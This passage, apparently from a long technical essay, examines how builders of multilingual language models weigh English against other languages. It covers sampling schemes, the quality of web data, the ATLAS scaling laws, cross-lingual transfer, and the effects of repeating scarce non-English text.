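A builder doesn't have to train on languages in the proportions in which they appear in the archive. The usual adjustment is temperature sampling. If q_i is language i's share of the available text, the builder draws from it with probability

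p_i = q_i^α / Σ_j q_j^α

The mix matches the archive when α = 1 and gives every language the same amount when α = 0. Values in between give small languages more than their share of the archive, but still less than large ones. Facebook chose 0.3 for XLM-R, which it trained on CC-100, and Google chose the same value for mT5, which it trained on mC4. At that setting, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about 8 times as much of the training mix, because 1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9.

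The drawback is that text in small languages gets repeated. Suppose those two languages have 1,000 billion and 1 billion tokens, and the builder trains on 300 billion in total. The small language gets about 11 percent of the training, or 33.5 billion tokens, so the model reads the same text more than 33 times. *Insights from Multilingual Curation* warns that temperature sampling often leads to overfitting in low-resource languages, where the model memorises the text instead of learning from it.

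UniMax, which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits the number of passes. The builder starts with the smallest language and allots it an equal share of the training budget, capped at, say, four passes over its text. The builder then divides what is left equally among the remaining languages and repeats the procedure with the next smallest. In the example, the small language would get 4 billion tokens and the large one 296 billion.

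The English share depends heavily on which of these methods the builder chooses. If FineWeb's 15 trillion English tokens are combined with FineWeb2's tokens in the 13 languages, English makes up 80 percent of the total, ignoring differences in how the two sources count tokens. Temperature sampling with α = 0.3 cuts that to 22 percent and raises Hindi from 0.1 to 3.3 percent.

The length of the training run determines whether the builder has enough text for this. In a run of 160 billion tokens, Hindi's 3.3 percent is about 5 billion tokens, a fifth of the Hindi text in FineWeb2. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B's, it is nearly 490 billion, and the model would train on the Hindi text 19 times.

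With no repetition, the 13 languages can supply only 3.7 trillion of those 15 trillion tokens, so at least 75 percent has to be English. If the builder accepts up to four passes, UniMax brings English down to 16 percent, level with Russian and Chinese, though Hindi still gets only 0.7 percent. The demand for tokens pushes builders towards English most clearly in very long training runs, and the strength of that pressure depends on how much text can be repeated without harming the model.

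### What the small datasets contain

For many languages, web datasets contain less usable text than their labels suggest. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) recruited volunteers to read samples from 205 single-language datasets in five public collections, including mC4. At least 15 of the datasets contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Even people who did not speak the language could often spot the problems.

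One reason small-language datasets contain mislabeled pages is that larger languages have so many more pages to misclassify. Suppose a classifier mistakes only one English page in 10,000 for Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A billion English pages then produce 100,000 false Dagbani pages, which could easily outnumber the real ones. Penedo and colleagues found that false matches from a larger related language sometimes made up over 90 percent of a small language's dataset. They listed words that are common in each language and rare in others. For about a third of the languages, more than a tenth of the documents contained none of the listed words. Filtering with the lists helped, but FineWeb2 still has more gigabytes of Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500, than of Swahili.

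Existing tests of language classifiers mostly used tidy, formal text. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) announced a test of 109 languages based on real web pages, which members of language communities labelled by hand. Its examples of mistakes by existing classifiers include an English citation about the names of Nigerian states labelled as Dagbani, a French list of holiday-rental ratings labelled as Maltese, and a Chinese reference labelled as Hebrew. The first two mistakes would add English text to a Dagbani dataset and French text to a Maltese one, so counting text by label understates how Western the data is.

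Correctly labelled text can also come from a narrow range of sources. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Most of these datasets are tiny, and some have fewer than 20 documents. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined nearly 6,000 combinations of language and region, each with at least 500 usable documents, and found that a third drew most of their text from a single website. In 83 combinations, one site supplied all the text, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations.

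Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. Their results suggested that site owners translate low-quality English pages into many languages at once. A builder who collects every page in a lower-resource language may therefore be collecting translated American or British clickbait.

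### What builders leave out

Held and colleagues' third step is accurate as a description of how text is collected. Penedo and colleagues processed every crawl they could get from 2013 to April 2024 and kept even languages with only a handful of documents. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that volunteers have suggested over 4,700 non-English web addresses for future crawls, so the organization is still looking for more non-English text.

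In large languages, builders have more web text than they need, and they choose what to keep by quality or permission. The Apertus developers kept only the best 10 or 33 percent of FineWeb2's documents in 20 high-resource languages (*Apertus*, 2025). HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual datasets, restricts its cleaned version to pages whose owners allow automated copying.

Being selective doesn't necessarily make a dataset less Western. *EngGPT2* (2026) took only German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb2. The same free download included Russian and Chinese, its two largest languages, each with far more text than any of those five, so a shortage of tokens can't explain the choice.

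## ATLAS: what adding languages costs in data and compute

EngGPT2's developers may have left out Russian and Chinese simply because they had European users in mind. But builders can also have a technical reason to favour some languages, because text in one language can improve a model's results in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Adding a language can also make a model worse at the languages it already handles, because they all share a limited number of parameters. The Facebook researchers who built XLM-R named this the curse of multilinguality.

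In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) made the largest public attempt to measure both effects. The group, from Google and three American universities, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Roughly 280 runs used a single language, 240 used two, and 120 used larger mixtures. The rest continued training from an existing multilingual model. All the text came from Google's MADLAD-400 dataset, which covers more than 400 languages. They tested the models in 48 of those languages, using a version of the loss that depends less on how the tokenizer splits words.

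ATLAS first fitted separate curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, and found that loss fell in much the same way in all six. The fitted constants imply a best ratio of between about 110 and 200 tokens per parameter, depending on the language. This is well above DeepMind's 20-to-1 rule, but I wouldn't read much into the difference because ATLAS used a different dataset and training settings. English is in the middle of that range and stands out only for how much text is available. The dataset, MADLAD-400, has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili, and the Hindi and Swahili curves flattened as the models trained repeatedly on the same text.

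### Counting text in other languages

The Chinchilla formula has a single quantity for data, D. Someone who wants to predict a multilingual model's loss in Catalan can enter the Catalan tokens alone, which ignores whatever the model learns from Spanish. Or they can enter all the tokens, which treats a page of Korean as if it were Catalan. Longpre and colleagues replace D with "effective data":

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i · S(D_i) + τ_other · S(D_other)

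D_t is the number of tokens in the target language. Each D_i is the number in one of up to three other languages that have their own weights, τ_i. D_other is the number of remaining tokens, which share one weight. The function S counts the first pass over a text in full and discounts later passes. The researchers estimate the weights from the training runs.

Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Catalan, 100 billion of Spanish and 500 billion in other languages. With invented weights of 0.2 for Spanish and 0.02 for the other languages, the effective data for Catalan would be 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla form, the figure would have to be either 10 billion, counting only Catalan, or 610 billion, counting every language equally.

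The formula predicted best when the researchers gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixtures. These languages do not have to be related to the target.

To test the formula, they fitted it to some of the runs and used it to predict the others. They compared it with the Chinchilla form and with an earlier multilingual law from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024). The scores below are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

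| Formula | Random fifth of the runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla form | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, target plus all others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, full formula | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Most of ATLAS's improvement comes from counting data in other languages, even when those languages all share a single weight. Separate weights for particular languages help only with language mixtures unlike those used to fit the law. On single-language runs, ATLAS beat the Chinchilla form only at predicting the largest models.

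### What another language costs

For the curse of multilinguality, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with the same number of tokens from each, and fitted a second formula:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D_t^β

K is the number of languages. With one language, this is the Chinchilla formula, with L∞ in place of E. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Since φ is positive, adding languages worsens the shortage of parameters, which is the curse of multilinguality. Since ψ is negative, adding languages slightly eases the shortage of text in each language, because the model learns something from the others.

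Suppose a builder wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. The added languages multiply the parameter term by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16 percent, and shrink the data term by about 5 percent. To bring both terms back to their old values with the least compute, the builder multiplies the parameters by 4^(φ/α), which is 1.4, and the text per language by 4^(ψ/β), which is 0.685. Each language then needs 32 percent less text, but the total for all the languages is 4 × 0.685 = 2.74 times as large.

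Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) also work out the case of twice as many languages in a blog post that shares the paper's short title, *ATLAS*. The last two rows below use the same exponents for larger expansions.

| Languages | Parameters | Text per language | Total text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 0.83 | × 1.66 | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 0.68 | × 2.74 | × 3.8 |
| × 10 | × 1.75 | × 0.53 | × 5.3 | × 9.3 |
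| × 50 | × 2.6 | × 0.34 | × 17 | × 44 |

Training fifty separate single-language models would take 50 times the compute of training one, while training one model on all fifty languages takes 44 times by this formula. With fifty languages, sharing a model therefore saves little training compute, but it reduces the text needed for each language by about two-thirds.

Adding languages means more data in total but less in each language, including English. Suppose a builder has a trillion tokens split evenly across 10 languages, so 100 billion are English. With 40 languages, the formula gives a total of 2.74 trillion tokens, of which about 68 billion are English. The English share drops from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. Nothing in this law requires a builder to collect more Western text as the number of languages grows.

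Each of the 30 new languages also needs 68 billion tokens. A builder using MADLAD-400 would have to go through the Hindi text nearly nine times and the Swahili text about 89 times. In the experiments behind the law, the researchers sampled every language equally, however little text it had, and they left repetition out of this formula. The shortage of text again pushes builders towards English. Adding more languages increases that pressure only because most of the remaining ones have little text.

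The 32 percent saving is also less certain than it looks. The published ratios imply a β of about 0.15, less than half the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.37. With the larger value, the same ψ would save only 14 percent. The two studies measured loss differently, so their exponents aren't interchangeable, but a small change in either exponent changes the estimated saving a lot.

### Other measurements of the curse

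In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, the Swiss group of Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found almost no curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40 percent, and the rest came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest languages in FineWeb2. When they kept those languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the loss in the other languages stayed stable. When they used temperature sampling to give small languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute these increases to the models' limited capacity and the poor quality of text in small languages, rather than to the number of languages itself.

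The natural-proportion result is weaker than it sounds. Gujarati, for example, makes up about 0.03 percent of the words in FineWeb2. Adding a few hundred languages of that size or smaller barely changes the training set, so it can hardly damage the model, but the model can't learn much of those languages either. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each addition requires far more data and compute. I suspect this explains most of the disagreement between the two studies.

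The effect of adding languages also depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model stores many blocks of parameters, called experts, but uses only some of them for each token, so it can store more without much extra computation. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 configurations with up to 32 experts on 1 to 200 languages. They compared losses in the same 12 languages after training on the same amount of text in each. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the average loss by 0.080 in ordinary models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts, an increase 83 percent smaller. When the comparison was repeated at one model size with different random seeds, the increase was 66 to 84 percent smaller.

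Dag and colleagues estimate that a 32-expert model expanded from 50 languages to 200 needs 1.92 times the compute to return the average loss on the original 50 to its previous level. At that point, 32 of the 50 still have a higher loss than before. A configuration in which none of the 50 got worse took 2.32 times the compute. Both figures are below the 3.8 that ATLAS gives for a fourfold expansion, partly because temperature sampling gives the new languages smaller shares of the training data. The models were small, with at most 590 million parameters active per token in the main experiments. When Dag and colleagues refitted the ATLAS formula to their runs, its errors were about two and a half times those of their own law, though ATLAS has no term for the number of experts.

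*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 50 to 200 languages would then take the same extra capacity as going from 200 to 800. This suggests that the difficulty of adding languages does not come from a hard mathematical limit. But the proof concerns the structure of the representations, which a real model still has to learn from its training text.

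### Which languages help which

To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of one target language. They then trained a second model on an even mix of the target and another language, and recorded how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If the other language makes no difference, the answer is 84 billion, half of them in the target language. The transfer score is

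(84 − d) / 42

where d is the number of tokens the bilingual model needed, in billions. A model that catches up after 63 billion tokens scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. For most of these languages, English text therefore helps more than the same amount of text in most other languages. A developer who wants the best possible model only for Indonesian or Turkish speakers may still have a reason to include English.

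Longpre and Ebrahimi think English, French and Spanish help so widely because of the quality, variety and quantity of their text on the web. If so, the advantage comes mostly from the same accumulation of text that Held and colleagues use to explain why the web is so Western, rather than from the languages themselves. DatologyAI's experiments in *Insights from Multilingual Curation* also support this explanation. Improving only the English part of the training mix raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages. Hebrew doesn't fit the explanation, since it has far less text on the web than Spanish.

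A shared script was the best predictor of transfer, followed by a shared language family. Language pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. The researchers suggest that a model can reuse the same tokens when two languages share a script. Both averages are negative, so adding a second language usually slowed the model's learning of the first. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every partner, so their five "most helpful" languages are only the least harmful. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) likewise found that mixing in another language brought no benefit when target-language text was unlimited, so adding English helps mainly when the target language is short of text.

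Training on one language can often improve a model's performance in a related one. Swedish and German helped Norwegian most, Indonesian helped Malay, and Hebrew helped Arabic. English interfered with Chinese, though less so in larger models. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A, except among languages that share both script and family.

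Foroutan and colleagues directly tested whether English or a related language is the better source of additional text for smaller languages. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and on languages written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or both as the main additional text. English and Russian worked about equally well when they made up at most half of the mix. At 60 percent and above, when the mix contained little text in the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. An even combination of the two gave the lowest loss.

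For Ukrainian or Kazakh, then, a builder could replace English with Russian, a non-Western language, and lose little or nothing, though speakers may object to a model built around Russian. But few languages have a relative with as much text as Russian. Hindi, the obvious helper for Nepali or Marathi, has about a fortieth as many tokens as Russian in FineWeb2. Swahili belongs to the same broad family as Yoruba and shares its Latin script, but its 770 million tokens are too few to replace trillions of tokens of English.

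The scores need some caution. Longpre and colleagues list scores for 1,444 language pairs, but they measured only 80 or 90 directly (the paper gives both numbers), all among ten languages with fairly large amounts of text. They trained a statistical model to estimate the rest from the results of further training a multilingual model on one language and testing it on another. Its estimates matched the measured pairs well, with an R² of 0.85. However, none of the ten was an African language, so the scores for Swahili or Yoruba have the least evidence behind them.

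The choice of test data may also make English seem more helpful than it is. ATLAS tested models on held-out web pages from MADLAD-400, and Thompson and colleagues found that much web text in smaller languages is machine-translated. A model trained on English web pages should be better at predicting translations of them. Nobody has checked how much this adds to the measured benefit of English.

We also can't tell from a lower loss what else a model has learned from English. On ordinary web text, the gain from learning how arguments or recipes are usually structured would probably hide the harm from learning English associations that are wrong elsewhere, such as linking doves with peace.

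### How much English a mixture needs

He and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, proposed a law under which English should not help Hindi at all. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indic and Sino-Tibetan. The loss in each group, they argue, depends only on that group's own share of the training mix:

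L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) · p_i^(−γ_i)

Here p_i is the share of group i, and the part in brackets is the Chinchilla formula with constants for that group. In one test, they fixed the Romance share at 20 or 50 percent and varied the balance between Germanic and Slavic text, which hardly affected the Romance loss. When they instead split the Indic languages between two groups, more text in one group improved the other group's loss.

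The exponent γ measures how much a language group gains from a larger share of the training mix. It was highest for Indic (0.131) and lowest for Germanic (0.068), which includes English. Doubling a group's share lowers its loss by about 9 percent for Indic and 5 percent for Germanic. If the goal is to bring each group as close as possible to what it could achieve alone, the best mix for the smallest model was 30 percent Indic and 13 percent Germanic. Shares proportional to the available tokens would have been 8 and 28 percent. If the goal is instead to minimize the sum of the raw losses, without adjusting for how hard each group is to predict, the best shares are 12 percent Indic and 23 percent Germanic. The right amount of English therefore depends on how much weight each group's loss gets, which scaling laws don't determine.

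Language groups can affect one another, contrary to what He and colleagues' law assumes. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 50 percent Chinese, 49.5 percent Spanish and 0.5 percent Japanese, and a second with the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. The law predicts the same Chinese loss for both, but the loss was much lower in the model with more Japanese, which shares many characters and words with Chinese. He and colleagues' groups also don't strictly follow language families, since "Indic" includes the Dravidian languages Tamil and Telugu.

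Cao and colleagues then looked for the best mix of ten languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Finnish, Croatian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Malay. For each method, they trained a model with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Mixture | English share | Average loss across the ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the ATLAS law | 1.5% | 2.54 |
| Equal shares | 10% | 2.44 |
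| Chosen with Cao and colleagues' law | 26% | 2.41 |
| Common Crawl proportions | 61% | 2.55 |
| FineWeb2 proportions, with English | 81% | 2.71 |

Giving English somewhat more than an equal share helped a little, while using the web's proportions was clearly worse than equal shares. Half of the ten languages are Western European, so a more varied set might do best with less English. The mixture chosen using ATLAS was more than half Japanese and Korean, and it produced a worse model than equal shares did. A formula that predicts the loss of a given mixture well can still be a poor guide to choosing one.

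The result was very different on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that asks a model to pick the most plausible ending for a short text. Its versions in other languages are translated from English. For the average score over five European languages, Cao and colleagues' best mix was about 96 percent English. It scored 35.6 percent, only slightly above the 34.3 percent for equal shares, and English itself makes up a fifth of the average. Still, a builder who chose a mixture by this test would train on almost nothing but English, which is the problem Held and colleagues saw in translated benchmarks.

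Foroutan and colleagues tested whether English and other languages trade off against each other. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the English share in two ways. The first set of runs held the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less data in the other languages. The average loss in those languages stayed roughly level until English reached about 40 percent, then rose. The second set kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English to them. Even at 60 percent English, or 135 billion additional tokens, performance in the other languages was no worse. The larger models followed the same pattern.

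Keeping English in the training data need not harm the other languages, provided their text stays in. But the second set of runs is also evidence against the idea that multilingual models need large amounts of English. The extra 135 billion tokens of English barely changed the average loss in the other languages, and they made the training run two and a half times as long. In the first set, English replaced up to 40 billion tokens of other text with little harm. Together, the results suggest that English can stand in for missing text, within limits, but adds little once a model has enough text in the other languages. The averages give more weight to larger languages, so a small language among the 30 could have gained or lost more than they show.

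### Starting from a multilingual model

A developer who needs only one language can avoid most of these questions by continuing to train an existing multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch. Their multilingual model had 2 billion parameters and had been trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. It was ahead at first in every language they compared, because its earlier training had included some text in that language. The model trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Below that range, continuing from the multilingual model gives a better result for the same additional compute.

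Larger models reach the crossover later. According to the researchers' fit, the compute needed to reach it grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.65, so the number of tokens grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.65. That puts the crossover for a model with 8 billion parameters between 350 and 700 billion tokens. Longpre and Ebrahimi warn that the exact point depends on the starting model and its mix of languages.

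Very few languages have that much text. In MADLAD-400, even Chinese, with 125 billion tokens, falls short of the lowest crossover for the smaller model, and Hindi would need at least 18 passes over its text to reach it. For nearly all languages outside the largest, it is better to start from a multilingual model.

That model does not have to be mostly English. The one in these experiments used UniMax sampling, which gave English 5 percent of the training and fifty other languages 1.42 percent each. The shares of English and the other Western European languages add up to only about a quarter of the mix. Most public models have a much higher English share, or an undisclosed one, and a builder who starts from one inherits its mix.

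## Arabic and German tests: stretching a small corpus with repetition and English

Starting from an existing multilingual model doesn't remove the shortage of text, because the model's developers faced it too. At 20 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 160 billion tokens, but FineWeb2 has only 25 billion in Hindi and MADLAD-400 has only 770 million in Swahili. A builder can train on the same text several times, change the training settings so that repetition does less harm, or add text in another language. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on small models, and the added language has nearly always been English.

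### What a repeated token is worth

Most early large models went through their training text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models on English web text to measure how much further passes, or epochs, help. Their largest model had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. When it was trained on 44 billion different tokens four times, its loss was 0.5 percent higher than with 178 billion different tokens. In a smaller model, scores on 19 language tasks also held steady up to about four epochs, then fell.

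To predict the effect of repetition, the researchers replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and its fitted value is 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6 percent less than the one before. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6. D′, the equivalent amount of new text, can't exceed 16.4 times U however long training continues.

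For Hindi, U is 25 billion, and D′ reaches 160 billion when R is about 6.65, so a builder needs between seven and eight epochs. The model processes 191 billion tokens but learns only as much as it would from 160 billion unique ones, which wastes about a sixth of the compute. The ceiling on D′ is 410 billion tokens for Hindi but only 12.6 billion for Swahili, enough by the 20-to-1 rule for a model of about 630 million parameters. According to this formula, a builder could train an 8-billion-parameter model without any English in Hindi, but not in Swahili.

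Muennighoff and colleagues also found that up to half the training tokens could be Python code without lowering the average score on the language tasks. They estimate that adding code and then repeating everything four times gives eight times the training tokens with little or no loss of quality. They tested this only with English, so it may not hold for a Hindi model.

### When repetition starts to hurt

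In the 2023 formula, the value of repeated text levels off but never becomes negative. Real models eventually overfit, and their loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the original Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens in full, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

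P · R · N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repetition, and it grows faster when the model has many parameters for each different token.

The new law favors larger models and fewer epochs than the earlier formulas. For 250 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the Chinchilla formula gives 280 million parameters and 12 epochs, the 2023 formula gives 500 million and 7, and the new law gives 700 million and 5. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models, which had perplexities of 25.3, 23.9 and 22.9 respectively (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better).

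In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more epochs. The later researchers traced this advice to constants that the 2023 team had taken from DeepMind's runs and that fit the team's own single-epoch models poorly. The two analyses agreed once those constants were refitted.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a fitted law. For each model size they trained a series of one-epoch models, then looked up how much new text gave the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a new one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to one half after roughly

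2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repeats. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 25 billion Hindi tokens, this gives 5.3 epochs. By then the model has read 107 billion repeated tokens, worth about 54 billion new ones. Together with the first pass, that makes 79 billion, half of what the 20-to-1 rule calls for. The formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, so its result for 8 billion is a long extrapolation. Still, it suggests that the 2023 formula is too generous to the Hindi builder.

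More epochs would probably not close the gap, since in Chai and Xiong's fit the loss stops improving at about this point. It is less clear how large a model a small corpus can support. With 500 million unique tokens, their fit reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters, but Lovelace and colleagues were still getting better results from the same amount of text at 2.2 billion parameters.

Training settings also matter, including weight decay, which makes memorising harder by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at every step. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that with scarce text the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value. Lovelace and colleagues raised it tenfold, and the overfitting penalty fell by about 70 percent. Strong weight decay makes a model slightly worse when it trains on each text only once, so it mainly helps builders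 who have far more compute than text.

Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay, larger models and an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. They estimate that, with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute, this recipe needs 5.17 times less data than their baseline. They then trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the ensemble, to imitate it, and this model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit. These methods don't require a second language, but even if the same gain carried over to Swahili, 770 million tokens would be equivalent to only about 4 billion.

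### Mixing German with English

For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Apple researchers trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of a small corpus and unlimited general text. In the main experiments, the small corpus was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, and the general text was English. The models had 101 to 539 million parameters.

The builder has to choose the German share of the mix, h. The number of passes over the German text is then

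r = h · D_total / D_target

where D_target is the size of the German corpus. In a run of 10 billion tokens with 50 million German ones, a 10 percent share means 20 passes. With too small a share, the model learns little German. With too large a share, it memorises the German text, and its loss on other German text rises.

The best number of passes grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, far above the usual rule of thumb of four. The researchers think the constant supply of new English text keeps the model from overfitting. French and Swahili behaved the same way when mixed with English, and so did mathematical text mixed with general web pages.

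The recommended mixtures contain very little German. With 50 million German tokens, the best mixture for predicting German was 9.5 percent German for the smallest model and 1.9 percent for the largest, with the rest in English. These models also ended up better at English than at German. On seven tests in both languages, a 340-million-parameter model chosen for its low German loss averaged 38.2 percent in German and 48.9 percent in English.

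The researchers' scaling law uses an effective amount of data:

D_eff = (1 − h) · D_total + τ · D_T

The first term is the English text, all of it new. D_T is the repeated German text, discounted as in the 2023 formula, and τ is the value of a German token relative to an English one. The predicted loss falls as a power of D_eff, with an additional term that depends on h. The researchers fitted the law to the first half of each German run, and it predicted the second half with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for a version that ignored repetition.

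The law is less reliable as a guide to choosing a mixture. Builders who followed it would typically waste 26 percent of their training tokens compared with the best mixture, but ignoring repetition would waste 88 percent. When the researchers applied the law to a German model larger than any used to fit it, the waste rose to 58 percent.

One reason is that the best number of passes changes with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web text, keeping the specialised share at 80 percent. On mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 in a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 and needed half as much training. They suggest using small models to pick three candidates, then testing all three at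 full size.

The Apple researchers also found that strict filtering can make a model worse when text is scarce. In English runs with a small model, they used either the top 1 percent of pages by quality score or the next 9 percent as the small corpus. The top 1 percent had better pages, but the model had to repeat them so often that its loss ended at 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the larger group.

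### Mixing Arabic with English

A developer with too little text in a language could tune the training settings or add English text. *Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in about 1,000 training runs, using 200 million Arabic tokens. The researchers limited the Arabic deliberately, as FineWeb2 has about 55 billion tokens of it. They could therefore also train Arabic-only models on up to 2 billion tokens and work out how much more Arabic would have helped as much as the English did.

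The tuning covered the learning rate and weight decay, including settings as strong as those Kim and colleagues recommend. For the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, adding English didn't help at all. For the larger ones it helped much more than tuning:

| Parameters | Drop in Arabic loss from tuning | Drop from adding English | Best English share, after tuning | Arabic needed to match, by loss | Arabic needed to match, by test score |
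|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 1.2% | 5.7% | 67% | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 600 million | 0.9% | 8.7% | 86% | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.43 billion | 3.1% | 12.9% | 90% | 3.2 times | 8.1 times |

The last two columns show how many times more Arabic text an Arabic-only model would need to match one trained on the mixture. Jeha and colleagues also report 13.4 for the largest model's test score, but that figure compares a tuned mixture with untuned Arabic-only models. It also corresponds to 2.7 billion Arabic tokens, more than they trained any model on. The 8.1 in the table is fairer because it compares models with the same settings.

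The researchers machine-translated ARC Easy, a set of science questions, from English into Arabic and tested the models on it. With the same settings, the largest Arabic-only model got 33.6 percent right and the mixed model got 40.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers think English helps in two ways: it prevents overfitting, and it teaches facts missing from the 200 million tokens of Arabic. Loss on Arabic text mostly reflects the first benefit, while scores on the science questions reflect both. But because the questions were originally written in English, facts learned from English text are especially useful for answering them. The gain could be much smaller on a test of Arab history or local law, which nobody ran.

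A modest amount of additional Arabic lowered loss more than adding English did. At 600 million parameters, an Arabic-only model trained on 500 million tokens had lower loss than the best mixture, which had 200 million Arabic tokens and as much English as was useful. The additional 300 million tokens are about half a percent of the Arabic in FineWeb2. Collecting that much text could be very hard for a language that is actually short of it, but the comparison gives an idea of how much it would help.

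The comparison with tuning is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Jeha and colleagues did not try ensembles, which were part of Kim and colleagues' full recipe. That recipe reduced loss as much as about five times the data would, without adding unique tokens or a second language. Adding English was equivalent to about three times the data. The two figures come from different languages, baselines and compute budgets, so they don't show that ensembles beat English, but English may not be the best option for a builder with plenty of compute.

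The number of useful passes varies widely between these studies:

| Study | Small corpus | Other text in the mix | Parameters | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion tokens | none | 2 billion | about 4 |
| Jeha and colleagues, before tuning | 200 million | none | 1.43 billion | 7 |
| Jeha and colleagues, after tuning | 200 million | none | 1.43 billion | 23 |
| Wang and Kanamori | 100 million | 20% | 520 million | 8 to 12 |
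| *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* | 50 million | 98% | 539 million | about 20 |
| Jeha and colleagues, after tuning | 200 million | 90% | 1.43 billion | 50 |

Tuning and other text both raise the number of useful passes, so a four-pass limit looks too cautious for a multilingual dataset. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, raising the limit to 15 passes would increase Hindi's maximum share from 0.7 to 2.5 percent. That is still small, and none of these mixture experiments used a model close to the size of Llama 3 8B.

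### Whether the added language has to be English

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2024) directly compared English with another added language in *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language*, the only study in this group to do so. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. About 250 million tokens of the target language, repeated some 20 times, made up 5 percent of the training, and the rest was usually English.

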